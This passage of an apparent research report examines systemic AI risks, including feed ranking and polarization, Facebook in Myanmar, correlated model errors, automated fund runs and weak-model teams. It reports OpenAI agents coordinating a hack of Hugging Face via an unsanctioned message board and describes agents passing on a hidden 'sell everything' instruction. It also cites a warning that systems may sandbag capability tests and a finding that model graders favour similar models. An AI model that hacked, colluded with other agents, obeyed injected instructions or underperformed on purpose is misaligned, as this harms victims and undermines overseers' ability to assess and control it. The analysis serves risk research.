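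The loop can also change what people write. Suppose 10 per cent of new posts on a site are angry, and an angry post draws twice as many replies as a calm one. If the site shows posts in proportion to their replies, 18 per cent of the posts people see are angry. If writers then copy the mix they see, 18 per cent of the next round of posts are angry, and ranking raises the share people see to 31 per cent. By the fifth round, 64 per cent of new posts and 78 per cent of the posts people see are angry, even though readers reply as they did at the start. Real writers would copy the mix only partly, and some readers would tire of the anger and leave.

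### What ranking promotes

Even a very simple ranking rule can make popular items more popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split into eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random positions. In the second, participants who saw the download counts also saw the songs in order of popularity.

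In every world, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently. The inequality was greater in the second experiment, but the ranking may not explain the whole increase, because that experiment also replaced a grid of songs with a single column. Success was also less predictable, because the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. A developer who tested such a list once would therefore see only one of the possible outcomes.

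Milli and colleagues studied a real recommender, Twitter's ranking algorithm. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order. The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the most recent tweets, and 0.24 more hostility towards political opponents. After reading them, users felt worse about their own political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations, a small shift that would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 43rd percentile.

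Twitter's internal tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, but users valued the ranked tweets only very slightly more overall and valued the political ones less. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger fell. But the new order mainly removed attacks on the user's own side, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. So giving each user what they ask for might not make the whole population less hostile.

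*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's ranked and chronological feeds in the summer of 2023. The average post in the ranked feed had about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological one. Posts by news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often in the ranked feed, and posts by political activists 27 per cent more often.

### Do feeds change opinions?

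The largest experiments found no detectable effect on opinions. During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram, and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. These people spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and hostility towards the other party did not detectably change. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, related experiments that cut reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, did not change attitudes either.

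These null results are the best evidence against large harm, because they come from real platforms, large samples and a tense election. But a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one kind of content. They used a browser extension to rearrange American users' X feeds for seven days in summer 2024, and 1,256 people completed the study. A large language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices.

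One group saw 91 per cent fewer of these posts than its control group, and afterwards rated supporters of the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 0-to-100 scale. Another group saw 23 per cent more of them and rated those supporters 2.5 degrees colder. Both margins of error extend almost to zero. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of change in American polarization. However, they measured these shifts the day after the experiment ended, and an effect produced in a week may also fade quickly. The changes in anger and sadness appeared only in surveys inside the feed.

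Moving the hostile posts down did not significantly reduce the time people spent on X, so a company might be able to do it at little cost. Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This is some evidence against the idea that ranking promotes hostility because it attracts replies. Identifying the hostile posts required a more capable program than the ranking itself, since a program that only counts replies cannot distinguish a threat from a joke.

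Gauthier and colleagues tested X's ranking by paying 4,965 users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25 per cent of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. Among the other 3,759 users, switching the ranking off had no significant effect on political attitudes.

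Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Ranking introduces users to new accounts, which they keep following after the ranking is turned off. This might also explain the null result from 2020, since people in that experiment had already been using ranked feeds. But users who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. The direction of the effect may also be specific to X in 2023.

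A small average effect can still change many people's opinions if a system has many users. The share of users who called the Trump investigations unacceptable increased by 5.5 percentage points. Among ten million similar users, that would be 550,000 people (between 80,000 and about a million, given the margin of error). This may not count as harm, because newspapers and campaigners also change people's political opinions, and most people do not regard that as damage in itself.

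### What experiments on individual users can miss

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a limited number of people and left everyone else's the same. In the example of the angry posts, suppose a researcher gives one reader a chronological feed in the fifth round. The share of angry posts that this reader sees falls from 78 to 64 per cent, so the researcher measures a ranking effect of 14 percentage points. But ranking had raised the share by 68 points, from 10 to 78 per cent. The other 54 points came from writers who adapted to the ranking, and their posts reach readers on either kind of feed. Milli and colleagues point out that the 2020 experiment could not detect such "general equilibrium" effects.

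Experiments also mostly report average effects, but a few people can commit a lot of violence. If ranking pushed one user in 100,000 towards violence, a study of 20,000 people would probably include none of them, while a country with 20 million users would have 200.

The effects missing from the experiment may not exist. If writers ignored what ranking rewards, 10 per cent of new posts would still be angry and the experiment would capture the whole effect. Reactions across a population can also reduce harm, for example when moderate users reply to false claims or when advertisers leave a site that has become unpleasant. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who left Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarized. But those people lost friends' posts, groups and advertisements as well as the ranking, and everyone else was still on the site. A better test would change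 the ranking for whole regions at once and compare them with regions where it stayed the same. Outside researchers would need the platform's help to run it.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's military began what it called "clearance operations" in Rakhine State. Soldiers killed Rohingya civilians and burned their villages, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. By mid-2018 Facebook had around 20 million users in Myanmar, according to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) it commissioned from the non-profit BSR.

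The role of organised groups is well documented. In 2018 an independent fact-finding mission reported to the UN Human Rights Council that extremist Buddhist groups had spent years spreading dehumanising language about Muslims, and that the authorities had condoned and repeated their message. The army had flown troops into Rakhine weeks before the attacks, and the mission took this as a sign of planning. Transcend relays a *New York Times* report that the military had used Facebook over several years to spread hate propaganda and false news. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) studied the military's role further by analysing material from 43 Facebook pages in the second half of 2017.

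Facebook also failed to remove much of this material. The UN mission called Facebook's response slow and ineffective, and Facebook (2018) accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. But this was a failure of moderation, which could also have happened on a site with a chronological feed.

The effect of the ranking is much less certain. Facebook ranked each user's News Feed by algorithm, so ranking must have influenced how many people saw each post. Using internal company documents disclosed by the whistle-blower Frances Haugen, Amnesty International (2022) argues that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred of the Rohingya. In March 2018 the chair of the UN mission said social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict, as Time reported. The mission was more cautious in its written report that September. It called Facebook a "useful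 instrument" for people spreading hate, and said an independent party still had to examine how far posts had led to violence.

Facebook told the mission that it could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in individual countries. BSR reported that posts had been linked to violence but that the relationship was "not fully understood", and advised the company to study how hate speech spread in Myanmar. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would need to know how many of the people who saw hateful posts would have seen them without the recommender, because they followed the pages that published them. The army planned and led the attacks, so they would probably have happened without any ranking, though perhaps with less public support or fewer civilian helpers.

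Facebook's dominance in Myanmar may have mattered more than its ranking rule. The UN mission noted that for most users there, Facebook was the internet. Most users who read a false story on Facebook would have had to look for a correction on Facebook too, whereas in a country with several popular news sites they might have found one on another site.

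## Do AI agents built on the same few models fail together?

AI agents are programs that use a language model to take actions such as placing trades. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and agents on different models also share many mistakes. In simulated markets, however, whether the agents all sell at once depends at least as much on shared information and trading rules as on a shared model.

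### How alike are the models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Good models agree on most questions simply because they are right, so the researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a Stanford University leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if models had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

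More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On the Stanford leaderboard, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer an estimated 74 per cent of the time, and having the same developer adds only about 2 percentage points. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer or basic design added more than high accuracy did.

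Some of this similarity may be harmless. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models may choose the same nearly correct answer. An error in the answer key would also exaggerate the similarity, because every model that gave the right answer would count as wrong in the same way.

The 60 per cent figure also differs from the correlation r that determines the effective number of independent systems. That correlation depends on how often two models fail on the same question, while Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both fail do so in the same way. Both matter in a market. If two trading agents misread the news on the same day but one buys and the other sells, their trades largely cancel out.

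*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models' answers are, adjusted for the models' accuracy. It takes how often the two models give the same answer, subtracts how often two independent models of the same accuracy would do so, and divides the result by the largest excess possible. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones, and 1 means they always agree.

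For example, suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64 per cent of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3 per cent of the time, so they would agree on 65.3 per cent of questions. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, the score is (80 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3), or 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. On this measure too, mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

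Shared mistakes weaken any safeguard that uses one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had models grade other models' answers without an answer key, and the graders favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A large version of Qwen, a Chinese model, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen's answers correct and 67 per cent of those from a version of Meta's Llama. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen 41 per cent.

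Both studies relied mainly on exam questions and on models that newer ones have since replaced. The trading experiment by Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models behave more alike, which suggests that the pattern extends beyond exams.

### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

A shared model's accuracy does not always make up for the similar mistakes its users make. In a 2021 theory of algorithmic monoculture, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that an algorithm can be more accurate than the methods it replaces and still make its users worse off once they all adopt it.

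Suppose two firms each have one job to fill, and one of the many applicants is outstanding. Each firm's own recruiter would rank that person first half the time. A hiring program would rank the person first 60 per cent of the time and second another 12 per cent. The firms choose in random order. If both rely on their recruiters, whose mistakes are unrelated, one of them hires the outstanding applicant 75 per cent of the time. If both use the program, they hire the top two people on the same list, which include the outstanding applicant only 72 per cent of the time.

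Each firm still gains by adopting the program, whatever the other does. If its rival uses a recruiter, the program raises the firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant from 37.5 to 45 per cent. If the rival uses the program, the chance rises from 35 to 36 per cent. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 36 per cent chance instead of the 37.5 per cent it had when both used recruiters.

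The result depends on the recruiters making unrelated mistakes, and it disappears if both favour graduates of the same university. It also disappears if the program is accurate enough. A program that ranked the outstanding applicant first 70 per cent of the time would do better than the two recruiters even if both firms used it.

Kim and colleagues tested the theory in a simulated job market with real résumés and job descriptions. As it predicts, the best applicants were less likely to be hired when every firm used the same model than when firms used different ones. But firms did best when they chose among the latest models from several developers. Although these models made more similar mistakes than a random selection did, their greater accuracy mattered more to the firms' results.

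A single shared model also helped the applicants who were hired, because they received offers from many firms and could take the job they liked most. Applicants the model ranked low did much worse. Suppose each of 20 firms interviews its top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms chose at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms in the simulation used a random mix of models, about 20 per cent got none. If all 20 used one model, they would interview the same people and reject the other 75 per cent, though some of those would be unsuitable anyway.

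### Investors that all sold

A run on a bank or fund is a more dangerous kind of joint failure because each withdrawal gives the remaining investors more reason to leave. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), an article on the European Central Bank's website, describes an experiment in which two kinds of automated investor faced this problem.

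The working paper, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, *Ex Machina*, sets out the rules of the game. A fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem (cash in) their share or stay. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that money the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so every redemption hurts those who stay. If W investors redeem, staying pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

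where θ is the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1. When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. An investor should therefore stay only if fewer than 20 others are likely to leave. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming is always better, and when it is above about 0.77, staying is always better.

Some of the investors were Q-learning programs, which keep an estimate of what each action pays, adjust it a little after every result, and usually take the action with the higher estimate. The others were copies of DeepSeek's language model R1, which received the rules as text and reasoned about what to do.

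The language-model investors and the Q-learning programs both chose correctly when the economy was clearly weak or clearly strong. The researchers then added a risk of default. The fund earned its full return with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing to those who stayed, which left the average payoff unchanged. The language-model investors behaved almost exactly as before, but the Q-learning programs all redeemed unless θ was above roughly 0.85. At a θ of 0.8, redeeming paid 1, while staying would have paid 1.6 on average if everyone had stayed and 1.05 even if all the others had left.

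They did so because each default cut a program's estimate of the value of staying by 10 per cent. Starting from 1.6, five defaults in a row bring the estimate below 1. When θ is 0.8, the chance that a given five rounds in a row all end in default is about 1 in 3,000, but training lasted 500,000 rounds. Once the estimate falls below 1, the program redeems every time except in occasional random trials, which become rarer as training goes on, so it seldom learns that staying would have paid more. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burnt by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too.

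Another test supports this explanation. When defaults were milder, so that investors who stayed got back 0.75 instead of nothing, but the average payoff was the same, the programs stopped redeeming in a strong economy. Making the programs learn more slowly only delayed the problem.

The Q-learning programs failed together because they applied the same learning rule to the same defaults, without communicating or planning a run. Their individual weakness helped cause the harm, since an investor who could work out the average payoff would have stayed invested.

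The language-model investors instead disagreed with each other. When θ was between 0.5 and 0.77, where the best choice depends on what others do, some redeemed and some stayed. In their written reasoning, some copies predicted that the rest would stay, while others predicted a run or prepared for the worst. All 30 had received the same instructions, and the researchers had set the randomness of the model's answers to its minimum, but tiny numerical differences between executions of the model were enough to change the decision. When each copy instead received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, they all reasoned in the same way and redeemed only if their estimate fell below a threshold.

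*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports another experiment, including 24 runs in which identical agents could see a shared record of past successes. In every run, all the agents chose the same option and left the other unused, and the group completed six jobs. The researchers also gave each agent a private random number and told it to take the other option if the number was below 0.22. If every agent had obeyed, the group would have completed about 7.5 jobs on average.

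The results probably differ because the agents were told different things. The fund game gave each copy no reason to expect the others to do one thing rather than another, while the shared record pointed them all to the same option. So knowing that agents run on the same model is not enough to predict whether they will act together.

### Shared models or shared rules?

Kohli (2026), an independent researcher and the sole author of the preprint *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tried to separate the effect of shared models from that of shared trading rules. The paper simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. The agents are simple rules, not language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real models and drew the market's movements from 33 years of American share prices.

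The simulated agents have very similar opinions. One company accounts for about 80 per cent of chatbot use worldwide, so two randomly chosen users have a 66 per cent chance of using the same provider. Kohli assumed that 40 per cent of the variation in agents' opinions comes from the individual client and 60 per cent from the model, and that 48 per cent of the model's share is common to all providers. The average correlation between two agents' opinions is 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or 0.49. At that correlation, the effective number of independent investors is about 2.0, however many clients there are. Even if no two clients used the same provider, the number would be only about 3.5.

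Kohli measured how far the agents themselves pushed down share prices in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods. The fall was no larger when a single provider supplied all the agents than when their opinions were independent. It was larger when agents managed more of the market, at about 1.4 per cent when they managed 5 per cent and about 2.2 per cent when they managed 15 per cent.

A shared opinion among agents mostly moves money from one company's shares to another's. If every agent prefers one carmaker to its rival, the first company's shares rise and the second's fall, but the market as a whole hardly moves. Market-wide selling came from automatic rules for limiting risk. Half of the agents reduced their holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30 per cent halved them after a loss of 15 per cent. Because these rules responded to the same market, they often took effect together.

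Speed made this worse. Agents that checked risk daily and traded immediately caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older kind of automated adviser, which reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates. This comparison has a wide margin of error.

Making the rules less uniform reduced the worst falls. Giving agents different risk limits cut them by 52 per cent, and spreading each sale over five days cut them by 24 per cent. When Kohli combined both measures with a cap on the agents' total trading on days of heavy selling, the worst falls shrank by 63 per cent, at no measurable cost to clients. Dividing clients equally among ten providers made no detectable difference.

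This seems to contradict Nagaraj and Lee, who conclude that the only way to reduce the risk from a shared model is to limit dependence on it in advance. But they are concerned with a fault in the model itself, and Kohli's results for that kind of fault partly support their conclusion. In one test, Kohli made a single provider's agents too pessimistic for five days. Share prices fell by 1.05 per cent when that provider served 80 per cent of clients and 0.19 per cent when it was one of ten equal providers. The number of providers made no difference when the same error reached all of them.

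So having many providers protects a market against a fault at one of them, but not against a mistake or trading rule they all share. Kohli's finding about market-wide selling may also depend on how the simulation represents opinions, since they are mostly about which shares to hold. If real agents often advised clients to leave the stock market altogether, a dominant provider could cause the kind of selling that Kohli attributes to risk rules.

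### Instructions that spread between agents

Agents that read one another's messages can also pass on a harmful instruction, such as a hidden command to sell everything and repeat the command to others. Such an instruction could spread quickly. In a simple simulation, a million identical agents exchange messages in random pairs, and any agent that receives the instruction obeys it and never forgets it. If one agent starts with the instruction, the number that have it roughly doubles each round at first. About 65 per cent have it after 20 rounds, and all but a few hundred after 23.

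These assumptions are extreme, and relaxing them can stop the spread. If only one exchange in ten passes the instruction on, and agents clear their memories after five rounds, each affected agent passes it to an average of 0.5 others and the spread soon stops. Variety among models can have the same effect. Suppose each affected agent would pass the instruction to two others in a population of identical agents. If the population is split equally among four models and the instruction works on only one of them, the average falls to 0.5.

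Nagaraj and Lee list variety and division into separate groups among the ways to contain such a spread. They add that cutting technical links, such as shared tools, may not be enough, because a compromised agent can also persuade others through ordinary messages. Their numbers are illustrative and don't measure how often real agents would obey such messages.

### Fragility that requires planning

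In the examples so far, agents could cause harm without unusual skill. Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School have studied a different danger, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). Well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

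Suppose a share is worth $100. Speculators who know this buy it at an average price of $102, pushing the price to $104. Positive-feedback investors see the rise and buy, pushing the price to $110. The speculators sell at an average of $107, for a profit of $5 a share, and the price falls back to $100. A program that judges each trade separately would count the first purchase as a mistake, because it pays $102 for something worth $100. The purchase makes sense only for a speculator that can predict how others will react and plan its later sale.

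A capability ceiling would help here, as it would against other deliberate attempts to cause harm. But coordination alone may require much less skill. Anand and colleagues cite experiments in which price-setting Q-learning programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. The positive-feedback investors can also be very simple, and a ceiling on the speculators' skill would not stop those investors from amplifying a fall that began for another reason.

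### Would real markets behave this way?

The best reason to take the simulations seriously is that some of the same mechanisms have already appeared in markets, though without language models. Kohli points to October 1987, when investors managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares using formulas that required selling as prices fell, and to August 2007, when funds with similar holdings chosen by computer all sold at once.

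The sizes of the effects are much less reliable. Kohli's simulated market contains only 20 large American companies and no traders who study the agents and bet against them. Such traders might soften a fall by buying when the agents sell too much, or deepen it by selling ahead of them. When Kohli replayed the crash of 2020 with agents managing 10 per cent of the market, the total fall grew by about 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of 2008, however, the total fall was no deeper, because the agents sold early and bought back before the lowest point.

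The fund game is further from a real market because it has no changing share price and its language-model investors received an exact formula for their payoffs. Their choices also depended on wording. Fewer copies redeemed when the researchers described the same problem without mentioning a fund, but describing the fund in plain language, without equations, made little difference.

Nobody has good figures for how much trading language-model agents do today. Anand and colleagues report that algorithms based on machine learning account for 60 to 70 per cent of share trading in the United States and other major markets, but that figure covers many kinds of automated trading. Kohli describes the use of AI agents to manage clients' money as still small, and assumes a figure for their share of the market. In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors that Kohli cites, 62 per cent said they used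 AI tools for investment decisions, and 22 per cent said they used them to help with portfolio decisions. Most of these people probably still place their own trades, so they have time to reject bad advice, though many of them may be getting the same advice on the same day.

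## Can many weak models together do what none can do alone?

Many copies of a weak model can solve problems that one copy almost never solves, but mainly when someone can easily recognise a right answer or divide the work into small parts. In most of the cases so far, deploying many systems multiplied the harm without making each system more skilled. Pooling attempts can make a group more capable than any one copy, so a test of one copy may understate what the group can do.

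### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to pool effort is to give the same model the same problem many times. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) did this up to 10,000 times per problem and measured the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt per problem and 56 per cent with 250. The best system of the time solved 43 per cent with one attempt. Repeated attempts could also cost less than a single attempt by a stronger model. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved about 30 per cent for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o solved 24 per cent for $39.

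The repetition formula assumes the same chance of success on every attempt, but that chance varies greatly between problems. Gemma-2B, a very small Google model, solved 0.02 per cent of a set of programming contest problems with one attempt at each and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. If its chance had been 0.02 per cent on every problem, it would have solved 86 per cent of them with 10,000 attempts. It must have had some chance of solving a few problems and almost no chance of solving the rest.

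Repeated attempts can't make up for a skill that a model lacks entirely. Eight models from the Pythia family, which probably saw less code in training, solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts each. These failures don't rule out a very small chance of success, however.

### Recognising a right answer

A problem counts as solved in the coverage figure even if nobody can tell which of the 10,000 answers is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 2 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 30 per cent of the time. In 200 attempts, it has a 98 per cent chance of being right at least once. The owner can find that right answer with a perfect checker. Without one, the owner might choose the most common answer, but the wrong answer will appear about 60 times and the right one about four times. Picking an attempt at random gives a 2 per cent chance of being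 right, no better than asking once.

An imperfect checker falls somewhere between. If it accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones, then in 1,000 attempts it accepts about 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 29 per cent of the time. Further attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but they don't raise that percentage.

Brown and colleagues found a large gap of this kind on mathematics problems. When a small Llama model went from 100 to 10,000 attempts, its coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent. Among the methods they tried for choosing an answer without a checker, the largest improvement was from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent.

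Programmers check code by running tests, which can miss errors. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, accepted programs that passed a short set of tests and then scored them with a much longer one. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers also penalized each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirms the link between low accuracy and false passes on three sets of coding problems.

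This weakens the SWE-bench result, because Brown and colleagues used the same tests to find solutions and to score them. A wrong program that passed would have counted as a success. Reliable tests are also hard to write. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects in its own test suite, and in all but one case the researchers had at first blamed the model. Most of these defects made the tests reject correct work, which is less serious for someone who can try again.

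### Voting on small steps

A group of models can work without a checker if it votes on steps so small that the right answer is always the most likely one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models had failed beyond five or six discs. The researchers asked small models for each move separately and accepted the first answer to lead every other by a set number of votes. The system solved the 20-disc puzzle without an error.

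If the right answer has probability p and there is only one rival, a required lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

p^k/[p^k + (1 − p)^k].

If each vote had a 99 per cent chance of being correct and the system took only one vote per move, it would almost certainly make a mistake within the first thousand moves. If the system accepted a move only once it led by three votes, it would have a 34 per cent chance of completing all the moves correctly. Requiring a lead of four votes would raise that chance to 99 per cent.

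Voting makes things worse on any step where a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If each vote has a 40 per cent chance of being right, voting until one answer leads by four selects the right answer only 16 per cent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues also defined the steps in advance, and acknowledge that a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle. Their result is good evidence that weak models can carry out a very long procedure, but not that they could devise one.

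### Teams of agents

Agents can also divide a task and exchange messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and a program joins their results without comparing them.
- Centralised: a lead agent assigns the work and checks it.
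- Decentralised: the agents debate as equals.
- Hybrid: a lead agent directs the others, who can also talk among themselves.

Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so its members had less each.

Teams improved most over single agents on financial analysis, where single agents succeeded 35 per cent of the time and centralised teams 63 per cent. Different agents could study news, company filings and business operations at the same time. Teams did worst relative to single agents on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where single agents succeeded 57 per cent of the time and teams between 17 and 35 per cent. To make one kind of wall, for example, a player looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and the team used up its budget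 on messages.

The effects on the other tasks were smaller. The best teams raised success from 32 to 35 per cent on web research and from 63 to 66 per cent on office work, while every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent at repairing software. Averaged over all the tasks and teams, the change was −0.3 per cent.

Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45 per cent of the tasks. This was the best-supported pattern in the data, and it suggests that teams add most where one agent does badly, so testing models singly may miss what they can do together. But teams don't always help where single agents do badly. On one set of command-line tasks, single agents completed only 34 per cent, and centralised teams completed 28 per cent.

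The paper reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, and the number of failed tasks rose far less. On average, single agents failed 53 per cent of tasks, centralised teams 54 per cent, and independent teams 63 per cent, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate. Nobody compared the agents' answers in independent teams, whereas the lead agent in a centralised team often noticed when another agent had left out something important.

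No team had more than nine members. One of the two models tested at different team sizes performed best with seven agents and worse with more. The number of messages also grew faster than the number of agents. A single agent took about seven turns per task, and the formula that Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted to their data predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten.

### Does talking help?

Later studies suggest that many of the reported gains from teamwork came from extra computing. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt by one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the lone model could also make several attempts. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues (2025), a single model answered 67.0 per cent of questions correctly and five debating agents answered 71.5 per cent. A vote among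 five answers, with no debate, reached 74.7 per cent.

Two other papers support this. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team only tied with a single agent, even with two to three times as much computing. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared teams and single agents with equal reasoning budgets on questions that require several linked facts. The single agent did at least as well unless its ability to use the text in its context was badly impaired. Teams may therefore still be useful when there is too much material for one agent, an advantage that *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) also lists.

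Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages cannot add information when every agent already has the same evidence. Messages can add information when the evidence is divided among the agents. For example, if three agents each see one coin toss and must say whether the number of heads is odd, any two of them can only guess, but all three together can always answer. Real agents may still fail to use what they are told. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with divided evidence, debating agents scored worse than random guessing among the four options.

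Debate can also spread mistakes. Let a be the chance that a round of discussion corrects an agent that is wrong, and b the chance that it misleads one that is right. The share of agents that are right then moves towards a/(a + b). If a is 20 per cent and b is 10 per cent, that share is 67 per cent, so discussion improves a group that starts at 50 per cent but worsens one that starts at 80 per cent. This calculation assumes that a and b stay fixed however many agents agree, which is unrealistic, but it may help to explain why teams added little when single agents already did well.

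Comparing a team with a single model at equal cost is the right way to decide whether the team is worth paying for. But a team that shows no advantage at equal cost may still be dangerous, because someone who wants to cause harm may be willing to pay for a thousand copies. If a team succeeds only because it makes more attempts, a single model given the same number of attempts could succeed too, and a test that allows the model only a few attempts won't reveal this.

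Researchers have also completed harmful tasks by combining models that each seemed safe alone.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents were individually highly capable, so the incident leaves open what weak agents could do together.

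### Testing a group

Combining many weak models works well when each attempt can be checked quickly and reliably, as when a guessed password either opens an account or doesn't. It also works well when the parts of a job don't depend on one another. It works badly when each step depends on the one before, or when checking an attempt takes weeks in a laboratory. Defenders can also limit the number of attempts, as a bank does when it locks an account after a few wrong passwords.

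Clymer and colleagues proposed a direct test of whether AI systems do better bioweapons research in larger groups. Developers would measure the quality of the research as the number of systems grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The test addresses a hypothetical risk they call "Hivemind", in which a large group might develop a weapon by sharing insights even if no member could do so alone. They warned that the systems might deliberately underperform as more of them coordinate, though developers could detect extreme cases by examining a random sample of their work. Individually weak systems would probably be less able to hide their skill.

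The results would be easier to interpret if testers also gave a single copy as much computing as each group used in total. If the single copy improved as much as the group, the gain would come from extra attempts, and a test of one model with enough computing could measure it. If the group did better, the gain would have to come from how its members divided the work or shared information.

Testers would also have to give the group a realistic checker for choosing its answers, because an answer key would make the group look more dangerous than it is, and having no checker might make it look safer. Stroebl and colleagues' experiment showed that the final score should come from a stricter check than the group used to choose its answers.

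The number of attempts matters as much as the number of agents. Gemma-2B solved 7.1 per cent of the contest problems with 10,000 attempts at each, but could have solved at most 0.2 per cent with ten, so a tester who stopped at ten would have seen little sign of the higher figure. Testers would also need to try several kinds of team, because a badly organised group can easily do worse than one of its own members, as it did on the planning tasks in Minecraft.

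## Could such failures reach the scale of a catastrophe?

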